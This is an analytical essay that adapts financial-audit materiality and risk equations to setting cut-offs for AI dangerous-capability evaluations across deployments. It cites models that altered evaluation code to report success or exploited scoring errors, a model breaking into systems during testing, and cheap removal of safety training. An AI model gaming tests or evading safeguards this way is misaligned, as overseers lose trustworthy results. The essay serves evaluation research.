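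The lack of a link between materiality and evidence in the experiment is harder to reconcile with the American inspection data, in which looser materiality went with fewer hours. One possible reason for the difference is that the managers in the experiment could examine whatever they liked, whereas in real audits a lower threshold automatically enlarges the samples unless the auditor changes something else.

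### Lower thresholds without better audits

A literature review by Litlabø and colleagues concludes that lower thresholds lead to more audit work and better audits. *Auditor Materiality Threshold and Audit Quality*, a British study, is consistent with that view. It found that companies whose auditors used lower materiality were less likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Their profits also depended less on discretionary accruals, the accounting estimates that managers have most freedom to influence. The study found some evidence that the link was weaker where the auditor depended more on the client for income.

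Pressure from a regulator seems to work differently. *FRC Quality Inspections and Materiality Judgment* followed listed UK companies from 2017 to 2022 and found that auditors lowered materiality after an FRC inspection. The same offices also lowered materiality on audits the FRC had not inspected. But audit quality did not improve, and the study suggests that the auditors were complying only symbolically.

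Auditors who voluntarily choose a low threshold may do so because they already intend to test more. After an inspection, an auditor can lower the published figure, which the regulator will see, and offset the change elsewhere, for instance by accepting a higher detection risk. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a lower threshold as proof of a stricter audit.

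### Who pays for a stricter threshold

Extra testing costs money immediately, while an error the auditor misses may never come to light. If the fee is fixed, the audit firm bears that cost itself. Auditors also have reasons to be careful, including the risk of lawsuits and reputational damage, and the Dutch evidence on controls suggests that these sometimes outweigh the cost. But in 2013 the FRC found that when a firm's guidance gave a range and left the choice to the auditor, the auditor often chose the top of the range. AI developers who set their own cut-offs face a similar conflict of interest.

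Written limits can restrain individual auditors. *The Influence of Audit Risk and Materiality Guidelines on Auditors' Planning Materiality* (Baldauf, Steller and Steckel, 2015) reports an experiment in which numerical guidelines narrowed the spread of materiality judgements. But similar judgements can still be lax, and the firms that wrote the limits in 2013 faced the same fee pressure as their auditors.

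Someone who relies on the audit can press the auditor to lower materiality. One audit committee chair told the FRC for its 2017 review that the committee had challenged the proposed materiality as too high. The auditor lowered it, and the company paid a higher fee. But only 7% of the 247 audit committee chairs in CEAOB's survey said that discussions with the auditor over the previous three years had changed materiality at all.

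CEAOB suggests that standard setters consider minimum rules for how far performance materiality must fall below overall materiality, with specific provisions for first-year audits. Such a rule would take part of the decision away from the people who pay for it. Regulators would also have to check that auditors had done the additional testing, to avoid the symbolic compliance that followed FRC inspections.

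## Which parts of the audit rule have a counterpart in AI evaluation

To decide whether to adopt the materiality rule, AI developers need to know whether the reasoning behind it still works when they are testing an AI model instead of a set of accounts. Auditors apply the rule inconsistently, but that doesn't settle whether developers should adopt it, since people can neglect a good rule.

An auditor decides how large an error readers of financial statements can tolerate. Similarly, an AI developer or regulator decides how much dangerous ability is too much to release without protection. Their tests are imperfect, so both plan around a stricter working figure. The chance that a serious problem gets through depends on how likely it is to exist, how likely other protections are to stop it and how likely the test is to miss it. When a company's controls are weak, the auditor does more testing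 or lowers the working figure, but the amount of error readers can tolerate stays the same. By the same reasoning, when a deployment is riskier, the developer should do more testing or lower the evaluation cut-off, while keeping the capability threshold where it is.

That conclusion holds only if the terms correspond closely enough.

| In an audit | In AI evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
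| Overall materiality | Capability threshold | Developers often set their own |
| Performance materiality | Cut-off | A test score, in different units from the threshold |
| Inherent risk: a material error arises | The model has the dangerous ability | Users may be able to add abilities after release |
| Control risk: the company's controls miss the error | Safeguards fail to stop misuse | The developer can change the safeguards |
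| Detection risk: the auditor's tests miss the error | The evaluation misses the ability | Depends on how well testers bring out the ability |

### What should set the capability threshold

Auditors base overall materiality on readers' needs. The equivalent basis for a capability threshold is the harm that society will accept, and Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive the threshold from it. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, then builds a risk model of how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm. It then sets the capability threshold at the level of capability where the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold.

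Suppose a regulator will let an AI model raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by at most one in a million. Under the risk model, the increase might be one in 100 million if the AI model only helps novices find published papers, and one in 10,000 if it can also correct their laboratory mistakes. The capability threshold would then lie between those two abilities.

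Koessler and colleagues don't want anyone to apply the result mechanically, because the estimates are so unreliable. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too loose if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. That gives a lot of discretion to a company that wants to release its model. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the underlying limit.

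The form of deployment could also affect the capability threshold, because a risk model has to consider who can reach the AI model and what obstacles they face. Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for asking mainly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely the harm is. They think this can make thresholds too strict, for instance where malicious people have no access to the model. On that reasoning, a developer could justify a higher capability threshold for a model it keeps in-house.

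The developer can avoid the problem by defining the threshold as the level of capability that would be too dangerous to release without safeguards. The threshold is then the same for every deployment, because the risk model always assumes a release without safeguards. Differences between deployments affect how sure the developer must be that the model falls below the threshold. The developer could instead set a separate threshold for each deployment, but it shouldn't then also lower the cut-off for the same reason, because that would count one risk twice, as an auditor would by adjusting twice for weak controls.

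Safety margins raise the same issue. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises building margins into thresholds to allow for uncertain estimates of risk. Such margins make sense for uncertainty about how much harm an ability would cause, which testing the model can't resolve, but the evaluation cut-off should account for uncertainty about whether the model has the ability. Keeping the two apart also makes the developer's choices easier to see. Raman and colleagues warn that capability evaluations can otherwise contain an unstated decision about how much risk is tolerable.

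### The cut-off as a working amount

Performance materiality leaves room for errors that the auditor misses and for small errors that add up. A cut-off serves the first purpose by leaving room for capability that the evaluation misses. If a developer expects a model exactly at its capability threshold to solve 70 of 100 laboratory problems, a cut-off of 60 allows for a model that does worse in the test than it could in practice.

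The audit rule's other job, allowing for small errors that add up, has only a loose counterpart. Two errors of £300,000 make £600,000, but a model that falls slightly short of the thresholds in both biology and hacking hasn't reached either one. Limits on harm do add up. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, for which regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A regulator with a single limit for harm from AI could similarly divide it among biology, hacking and other dangers, giving each less than the total. But that would tighten the risk thresholds, and therefore the capability thresholds, before anyone had chosen a cut-off.

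The units also differ. An auditor can set performance materiality at 60% of overall materiality because both are amounts of money. A threshold such as "meaningful help for a novice" is not a number, so a developer has to work out what score a model with that ability would get before deciding how far below that score to put the cut-off.

### How the risk equation carries over

The audit risk equation counts only the errors that the auditor misses, since the company corrects the others or the auditor warns readers about them. But a developer that finds a dangerous ability may add stronger safeguards and release the model anyway, and those safeguards can fail too. The equation needs a second route to harm:

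Risk = A × [M × F + (1 − M) × S]

A is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and M is the chance that the evaluation misses it. F is the chance that ordinary safeguards would fail to stop someone determined to misuse it, and S is the same chance for the stronger safeguards the developer adds after a warning.

Suppose A is 20%, M is 10%, F is 50% and S is 5%. The missed ability contributes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%, and the detected ability contributes 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.9%, so the total risk is 1.9%. Even an evaluation that never missed would leave a risk of 1%, so in this example a stricter cut-off could remove at most just under half of the risk. If the developer withheld every model that triggered a warning, the risk from detected abilities would disappear and the auditors' equation would apply.

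Developers can measure how often some safeguards fail, but the figures soon go out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that classifiers let some harmful requests through, and that confidence in them declines as attackers find new methods. The risks can also be linked, as in an audit, because a careless developer may run weak evaluations and build weak safeguards. Multiplying the average failure rates of the two would then understate the danger.

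### One model deployed three ways

The developer with the 100 laboratory problems could keep its model inside the company, sell monitored access or publish the model's weights. The table shows how an ability that the test misses could lead to harm. Its figures for the situation before the test are invented.

| Deployment | Model has the ability | Evaluation misses it | Safeguards fail | All three |
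|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Monitored access | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Downloadable weights | 25% | 20% | 100% | 5% |

Keeping the model inside the company changes only the safeguards term. Outsiders who might want a biological weapon can't use the model unless they steal the weights or get help from an insider. But internal use is not always the safest case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product. If the danger is that the model breaks into other systems, as an OpenAI model did during testing, keeping outsiders away does little to prevent it. Gomez and colleagues add that external checks largely miss internal use before release.

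With monitored access, strangers can try to get past the safeguards, so a failure is more likely. But the developer can still act if it discovers the dangerous capability late. The chance of a miss stays at 10% only while customers use the system the developer tested. If the developer later connects the model to new tools or loosens a filter, the result may no longer apply.

Publishing the weights changes all three terms. Removing the safeguards can be cheap. Lermen and co-authors undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for less than $200 of computing (cited in Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Users can also train the model for a new purpose or connect it to other software, which may give it a new ability. An evaluation of the original is therefore more likely to miss what a modified version could do. In the table, losing the safeguards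 doubles the risk compared with monitored access, and the other two changes multiply it by a further 2.5.

Testers can learn something about modified versions of a model by trying to make the same modifications themselves. For example, a developer could train the model on laboratory work before testing it, and learn something from the result about what users could achieve. Toh and Jain's conclusion that an evaluation of the original model reveals little about modified versions is too strong in such cases, although a developer still couldn't try everything that thousands of users might.

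Deployment risk therefore depends mostly on safeguards in the first two cases. In the third, it also affects what the evaluation has to measure, and lowering the cut-off on an unsuitable test would be a poor substitute for a better test.

### Objections to the comparison

A developer might reasonably respond to a risky deployment by improving its safeguards and leaving the cut-off alone. Auditors don't have that choice, because they can't change a company's controls. In the monitored-access example, halving either the failure rate of the ordinary safeguards or the miss rate would cut the risk from a missed ability from 1% to 0.5%. Koessler and colleagues' simplest scheme would allow either, since a company may choose any measures that bring the risk below the limit. If better safeguards would be less of a burden than the extra false alarms from a stricter cut-off, the developer should choose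 the safeguards.

This objection is strong when the developer monitors access to the model but weak when the weights can be downloaded, because the developer then has almost no lasting safeguards to improve. Developers also use evaluations to decide which models need strong safeguards. A developer could avoid that decision by protecting every model as if it were dangerous, but it would then block legitimate work with harmless ones.

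Severity is harder to include, because the audit risk equation contains only probabilities. It doesn't distinguish an error just above overall materiality from one ten times larger. A developer has to account for that difference, because a dangerous biological capability that an evaluation misses might lead to ten deaths or ten thousand.

A developer can account for severity by accepting less risk for worse harms. Auditors might aim for an audit risk of 5% whatever the size of the error, but safety regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many. If a developer accepts one-hundredth of the risk for a much worse harm, and nothing else changes, its evaluation has to miss the dangerous capability one-hundredth as often. The evaluation becomes stricter, but the capability threshold stays the same. Choosing the limit is still difficult. Koessler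 and colleagues report that acceptable limits for an accident killing 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms and search engines, already combines the auditors' risks with severity. Auditors must assess inherent, control and detection risk for each obligation before they design their tests. They should also consider how likely the platform is to face a crisis and, separately, how severe its exposure would be. The regulation's recitals don't explain how to combine likelihood and severity.

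Another difference is that auditors work for identifiable readers. An investor who distrusts the accounts can sell the shares or demand a higher return. Someone infected in a biological attack may never have heard of the developer, let alone relied on its evaluation, so the auditors' test of what would change readers' decisions can't be applied to that person.

This affects who should set the capability threshold and how, but someone still has to set it. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators elsewhere look at the risks people accept in daily life, copy limits from other industries or, less often, weigh costs against benefits. American nuclear regulators have consulted the public. A developer that sets its own threshold without any such process is much like company directors who decide how large an error in their own accounts must be before it counts.

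The remaining objection is that an auditor gives an opinion on accounts the company has already written, mostly about past transactions, while an evaluator has to forecast what unknown people will do with a model. Auditors make some forecasts too, such as whether a company can stay in business, but they do most of their sampling from a complete list of past items, and an evaluator has no such list of future harms.

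Only part of an evaluation is a forecast, however. Whether a model can solve a laboratory problem today is a matter of fact, and detection risk can apply to that question much as it does in an audit. The developer is forecasting when it estimates how people will use the model and whether the safeguards will hold. Because those conditions change, Brundage and colleagues want any certificate to name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and to lapse when any of these changes materially. A cut-off needs the same limits, so a developer that chose a cut-off of 60 for monitored access should reconsider it before publishing the weights.

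### What proposals for AI auditing borrow

Financial auditors distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance, which requires stronger evidence. Brundage and colleagues extend this distinction to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of leading developers.

| Level | Length of work | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | One system, relying heavily on the company's statements |
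| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems, internal records and staff in different teams |
| AAL-3 | Years | Model internals and any process or decision |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything needed to detect deliberate deception |

They equate reasonable assurance with AAL-2. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the forefront. They estimate that AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 costs $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

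Higher assurance levels suit higher stakes, so the scheme follows the best-supported part of the audit rule, which is to do more work when a mistake would matter more. Brundage and colleagues also compare system cards (developers' reports on their models) to financial statements, and safety measures to internal controls. But an assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in a finding and doesn't determine how serious a finding must be to matter. An AAL-3 auditor might be sure that a classifier misses 2% of dangerous requests and still have no agreed way to decide whether 2% is too many.

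Brundage and colleagues use the word "material" often, but their glossary doesn't define materiality. They treat an auditor's income from one client as material if it could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence, and they cite benchmarks from other fields of 10% or 15% of annual fees. They say nobody has yet agreed which changes to an AI system should count as material. Their scheme also focuses on models whose weights stay private, so it gives little help with open-weight release, where a missed dangerous capability is hardest to undo.

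Other proposals let whoever writes the requirements decide how large a failure must be to matter. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) models its "criterion audit" on financial auditing. The auditor decides whether a system meets each published criterion, and the system complies only if it meets them all. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety policies. A company with a very loose capability threshold could pass such a review if it kept to that threshold. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is a basis for checking whether management processes exist.

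*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to the risk equation by proposing to measure the uncertainty attached to each audit criterion. But an auditor would use that measurement to judge how far to trust a result, which is again a question of confidence.

Many of these ideas are also untested. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI systems, found that over 66% were concepts or proposals and that most lacked an independent outside auditor. It concluded that they resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

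The EU's rules for online platforms define a materiality threshold as the point beyond which a platform's misstatements or departures from its obligations, "individually or aggregated", would reasonably affect the audit's results (EUR-Lex). The quoted phrase is close to the accounting definition, but the accounting test considers effects on readers' decisions, not on the audit's results. An AI evaluator who adopted the EU test would still need someone to decide how much dangerous capability should change the evaluation's result.

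## How far a cut-off should move when deployment risk rises

Once a developer has a capability threshold, it can adapt the auditors' risk equation to calculate how far below the threshold to set the cut-off. Some of the inputs are guesses, but even rough values show which inputs matter most. A small error in estimating how well the testers brought out the model's ability moves the cut-off more than losing every safeguard does.

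### Deriving the cut-off

A model exactly at the capability threshold would score T if testers brought out everything it could do. They rarely manage that, so on average the model scores lower by the elicitation gap, g. The score also varies by chance, depending on which limited set of tasks the test includes. The standard error, σ, measures the typical size of that variation.

The developer then decides what chance it will accept of missing a model at the threshold. Call that chance β. If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around their average of T − g, the cut-off is

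c = T − g − zσ

Here z is chosen so that a share β of scores fall more than z standard errors below the average. It is 1.28 for a β of 10%, 1.64 for 5% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

Suppose a developer tests for hacking ability with 150 tasks. It expects a fully elicited model at the threshold to solve 60% of them, and it estimates the elicitation gap at 5 percentage points. If the tasks behave like independent draws from a large pool, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150, or about 4 percentage points.

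To find β, the developer divides the risk it will tolerate by the other risks, as an auditor does to find detection risk:

β = tolerated risk ÷ (chance of the dangerous ability × chance that safeguards fail)

The tolerated risk covers only abilities that the test misses. If the tolerated risk is 1%, the model has a 20% chance of having the ability, and safeguards fail half the time, then β, the chance that the test misses the ability when the model has it, is 0.01 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5), or 10%.

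| Safeguards | Tolerated risk | β | Cut-off | Solved tasks that trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail half the time | 1% | 10% | 49.9% | 75 of 150 |
| None | 1% | 5% | 48.4% | 73 of 150 |
| None | 0.02% | 0.1% | 42.6% | 64 of 150 |

Removing the safeguards halves β but lowers the cut-off by only 1.5 points, or two tasks. The elicitation gap lowers it by 5 points. If the developer has underestimated that gap by 2 points, the error is larger than the entire adjustment for safeguards. Cutting the tolerated risk to one-fiftieth lowers the cut-off by 5.8 points, slightly more than the elicitation gap does.

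The cut-off moves so little because the normal curve falls away quickly. Reducing the chance of a miss from 10% to 5% moves the cut-off by only about a third of a standard error. The auditor's sample size changed little with control risk for a similar reason.

The same calculation applies to the developer choosing between cut-offs of 60 and 50 on its 100 laboratory problems. It expected a model at the threshold to solve 70. With a 5-point gap and a β of 10%, it should treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least 60 problems. If it publishes the weights and halves β to 5%, the cut-off drops to 58. A cut-off of 50 would make sense only if the developer wanted a β of about 0.05% or expected a much larger elicitation gap.

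These cut-offs are somewhat cautious, because β is the chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold, and a model well above it is easier to catch. For example, a model that could solve 70% of the hacking tasks with full elicitation would average 65% in the test and almost never score below 48.4%. The miss rate across dangerous models should therefore be lower than β, provided the estimate of the gap is right.

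### Adding tasks instead

With 600 tasks instead of 150, the standard error halves to 2 points. At a β of 5%, the cut-off can then be 51.7%, higher than the 49.9% for a model with safeguards tested on 150 tasks. To keep the cut-off at 49.9% after losing the safeguards, the developer needs about 250 tasks. More testing can therefore replace some of the tightening of the cut-off, as it can in an audit.

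Running the extra tasks is fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* estimates that an attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens (short pieces of text a model reads and writes) costs around $10 on average, so running 450 more tasks five times each would cost about $22,500.

Writing good tasks is harder. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology test for which OpenAI asked PhD scientists to write up laboratory procedures they had used. It received more than 100 and kept 52, with three questions on each, for a total of 156 questions. Many test sets are smaller. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AISI set of 71 short hacking tasks. With 71 tasks, the standard error in the example would be 5.8 points, and the cut-off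 at a β of 5% would fall to about 45%.

Adding tasks can't raise the cut-off above 55%, because a larger test doesn't close the elicitation gap. It also doesn't make the developer any surer how large the gap is. If the estimate of 5 points could easily be off by 5, the developer should combine that uncertainty with the standard error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. At a β of 5%, the cut-off is then 44.5% with 150 tasks and 46.1% with 600. Quadrupling the number of tasks raises the cut-off by 1.7 points, about half as much as when the developer was sure of the gap.

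### How large the elicitation gap is

Researchers have measured gaps from almost nothing to more than 60 points. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports the largest. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts.

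More recent models still depend on their scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on general tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points more with its best scaffold than with its worst. This gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. One scaffold also had different tools, so its structure may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5 varied by only about 6 points. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the better scaffolds than Anthropic's weaker models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

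A model's score also depends on how many tokens it can use before the tester stops it. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limits well above those usually published. Average scores rose by about 12 points on two sets of very hard academic questions, but by 1.3 points or less on two software-engineering tests and one medical test. The software tests already had generous limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software tests when the starting limit was only 1 million tokens. The gap therefore depends on the tester's starting limit as well as on the model, so a developer can't copy a figure for g from someone else's evaluation.

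Hacking tests seem especially sensitive to the token limit. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of task a leading model completes 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. AISI also found that each doubling of the limit added about the same number of points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might solve 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, an attacker who used only twice as many tokens as the tester would produce the whole gap assumed in the example.

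The gains do not always continue. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on two simulated networks, but McFadyen and colleagues later saw two of five models level off on one of those networks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens on a hacking test but gained almost nothing from a much higher limit, apparently because it had been spending its tokens on unproductive work.

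OpenAI looked for the gap directly before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, and trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. Training made little difference to its hacking scores, and none of three further methods added more than 4 points. Biology scores improved more, partly because the original model had refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero, and the trained model scored above the approximate level of human experts. A tester who mistook those refusals for ignorance would have badly underestimated the model.

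Some gaps come from ordinary faults in the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers raised a hacking score by 10% just by installing missing software packages. A developer can find such faults by reading the records of failed attempts, which is far less of a burden than lowering the cut-off to allow for them.

### Deployment also changes the gap

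Deployment affects the elicitation gap because some methods are available only to people who hold the weights. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let an openly available model improve itself without outside help, using methods that included repeated attempts, better instructions and training on its own successes. With eight hours on one high-end chip, they raised its score on a hacking test by more than 40% of the starting score, which would take a score of 50% to more than 70%.

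Attackers can't always use these gains. They can't keep trying if a company's login system locks an account after several failures, but they can if they are examining a copy of a program on their own computer, where they also learn at once whether an attack has worked. On one of McFadyen and colleagues' academic tests, telling the model whether each answer was correct raised the gain from repeated submissions from 9 points to 25.

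If publishing the weights raises the gap from 5 points to 15, the cut-off in the example falls from 49.9% to 38.4%. Of that 11.5-point drop, 10 points come from the larger gap and 1.5 from losing the safeguards. The developer could avoid much of the drop by training the model for hacking before the test, as OpenAI did.

Barnett and Thiergart would object that no value of g is safe, because an evaluation can show what a model can do but can't set an upper limit on it. This is a serious problem when a model acts on its own, because it might use abilities no tester has found. For misuse, they accept that testers need only outdo the likely attackers, though they doubt that testers do so today. Outdoing attackers is harder once the weights are published, since attackers then have the same access as testers and can keep working for years. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they propose that developers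 publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate, and let outside experts review them. A stated value for g, with reasons, would give those experts something specific to challenge.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

The audit equation limits misses but not false alarms, so a developer could satisfy it by treating every model as dangerous. Decision theory offers an alternative method that accounts for both mistakes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends choosing the action with the lower expected loss.

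Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, given its test result. Taking precautions with a safe model causes a loss, L_false, and failing to take them with a dangerous one causes a loss, L_miss. Precautions are worthwhile when p × L_miss is greater than (1 − p) × L_false, which means when

p > L_false ÷ (L_false + L_miss)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model once the chance that it is dangerous passes 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1%. In both cases the developer may be restricting a model that is probably safe. Elkan gives a similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

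Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different starting points. Withholding a model costs its developer the same revenue whether or not the model is dangerous. If the lost revenue is 1 and releasing a dangerous model causes harm of 10, L_miss is 9, because preventing the harm would have meant losing the revenue.

To turn p into a cut-off, the developer needs to know how both safe and dangerous models score. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous and average 55% on the 150 hacking tasks, and that the rest average 45%. The chance that a model is dangerous then passes 10% at a score of 48.7% and 1% at 44.9%, so making a miss 11 times as harmful lowers the cut-off by 3.8 points. Losing the safeguards, which doubles L_miss from 9 to 18, lowers it by 1.1 points. The audit equation gave 1.5 points, so by either method, losing the safeguards justifies only a small move on its own.

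The audit equation and the expected-loss rule give different cut-offs for a larger test. With 600 tasks and a β of 5%, the audit equation raises the cut-off to 51.7%. The developer still misses 5% of models at the threshold, so the extra testing only reduces false alarms. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the expected-loss rule sets the cut-off at 49.7%, where the miss rate is about 0.4% and the false-alarm rate about 1%. With losses that unequal, this is a better use of the extra tasks.

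The expected-loss rule also accounts for severity, since a deadlier ability has a larger L_miss. But for the worst harms nobody can estimate that loss well. If a developer thought a miss was a million times as bad as a false alarm, it would have to act at a one-in-a-million chance of danger, and no test of 150 tasks could show that the chance was lower. The developer also has a reason to underestimate L_miss, because it bears much of the loss from a false alarm while strangers bear most of the loss from a miss.

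A regulator could combine the two methods, using the audit equation to set the highest acceptable miss rate and expected loss to decide whether to go lower. British nuclear regulation takes a similar approach. Koessler and colleagues report that it treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Costs can influence the decision between those limits, but they cannot justify a risk above the upper one.

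### What false alarms cost

A stricter cut-off wrongly flags more safe models. In the example, a safe model that averages 45% in the test would trigger a false alarm 11% of the time at a cut-off of 49.9%, 20% of the time at 48.4% and 72% of the time at 42.6%.

The downside of a stricter cut-off depends on what the developer does when a model crosses it. If the developer withholds a model with useful hacking skills, defenders lose a tool. AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and each found something worth fixing. If the developer instead blocks only suspicious requests, most customers notice nothing, although security researchers may find legitimate work harder.

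No such filter would last on a model with downloadable weights, so a false alarm there may mean the developer doesn't publish the weights at all. The riskier deployment can therefore raise both L_miss and L_false. If both double, the expected-loss rule leaves the cut-off unchanged. L_false rises less if the developer can still offer monitored access, because users then lose only the extra benefit of having the weights themselves.

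Developers can also check an alarm before acting on it, much as auditors test more items after a worrying sample. After an alarm at the strictest cut-off, 42.6%, the developer could run another 450 tasks and apply a cut-off of 48.8% to all 600. At most about 3% of safe models like the one above would still trigger an alarm. But the developer could now miss a dangerous model at either stage, so the chance of a miss could rise from 0.1% to as much as 0.2%.

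Some false alarms come from the model's behavior rather than from chance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites models that changed the evaluation's code to report success or exploited scoring errors. Reading the records can also reveal such cases.

A test can also become too easy for any cut-off to be useful. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of short hacking exercises. Lowering a cut-off from 50% to 40% makes no difference to models that score near 100%. The developer needs harder tasks to tell which of them has reached a higher capability threshold.

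### Combining several evaluations

If an alarm on any one of several tests for the same danger is enough to flag a model, a dangerous model goes undetected only if every test misses it. Three independent tests that each miss 10% of dangerous models would together miss only 0.1%. But if each raises a false alarm for 11% of safe models, about 30% of safe models will trigger at least one. The tests are also unlikely to be independent. If the same poor scaffold limits the model's performance on all three, the combined miss rate could be close to 10%.

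The rule for combining test results can decide the outcome of an evaluation. After OpenAI's training, gpt-oss scored above human experts on some biology tests and well below them on others, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. A developer that acted on any expert-level score would have raised an alarm, but one that required expert-level scores on every test would not. Wallace and colleagues compared the overall pattern with that of o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. The trained version generally scored lower, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

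Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the first approach by placing all tests on a single scale of danger and taking the highest level that any test detects. If the tests are equally sensitive along the scale, at a rate r, the chance of detecting nothing within a distance m below an AI model's true level is e^(−rm). A developer that responds only to danger detected at or above the threshold will therefore miss a model exactly at the threshold. If r is 3, also responding to danger detected up to one unit below the threshold cuts the chance of missing that model to 5%, and cutting it to 0.1% takes a margin of 2.3 units. The auditor's sampling formula has the same exponential form. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never detect danger above a model's true level, so their analysis can't show how many false alarms the wider margin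 would cause.

Tests for different dangers create the opposite problem, because a miss on any one of them can lead to harm. Auditors of company groups face a similar problem when they divide the work among subsidiaries. AUASB defines aggregation risk as the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality for the group's accounts as a whole. The group auditor reduces this risk by setting a lower performance materiality for each part of the group. If a developer divides a total tolerated risk of 1% among three equally likely dangers, each gets a third of a percent. For a model without safeguards, that lowers each cut-off from 48.4% to 46.5%. A safe model that averaged 45% on all three tests would then have about a 73% chance of at least one false alarm, if the results were independent.

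Risk also accumulates across releases. If ten open-weight models each have an independent 1% chance of being released with a dangerous ability, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will be. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels in small steps if each developer considers only what its own model adds to those already available. A developer that expects many more releases should therefore tolerate less risk from each.

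The skills needed for a single dangerous task can add up too, as small misstatements do. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that barely fails every part of such a task and so looks safe, but could learn the missing pieces while working on it. Lowering the cut-off on each test would catch some of these models, along with many harmless ones. A long exercise that requires all the skills together, such as AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, tests the combination directly.

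## How developers and regulators set margins in practice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy on dangerous capabilities, and the European Union has a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. None of them calls for a lower evaluation cut-off when a release is riskier. The companies change the safeguards instead. Where they leave a margin below a capability threshold, they base it on how fast their models are improving or on how much they trust their tests.

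The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| Document | What sets the margin | Is it a number? | Does it vary with the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's case that risk is low | Not since October 2024 | No, but safeguards do |
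| OpenAI | The company's judgement | None published | No, but safeguards do |
| Google | Expected progress before the next assessment | No | No, but some small releases can skip the assessment |
| EU Code | Uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards | No | It can, but the Code sets no rule |

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

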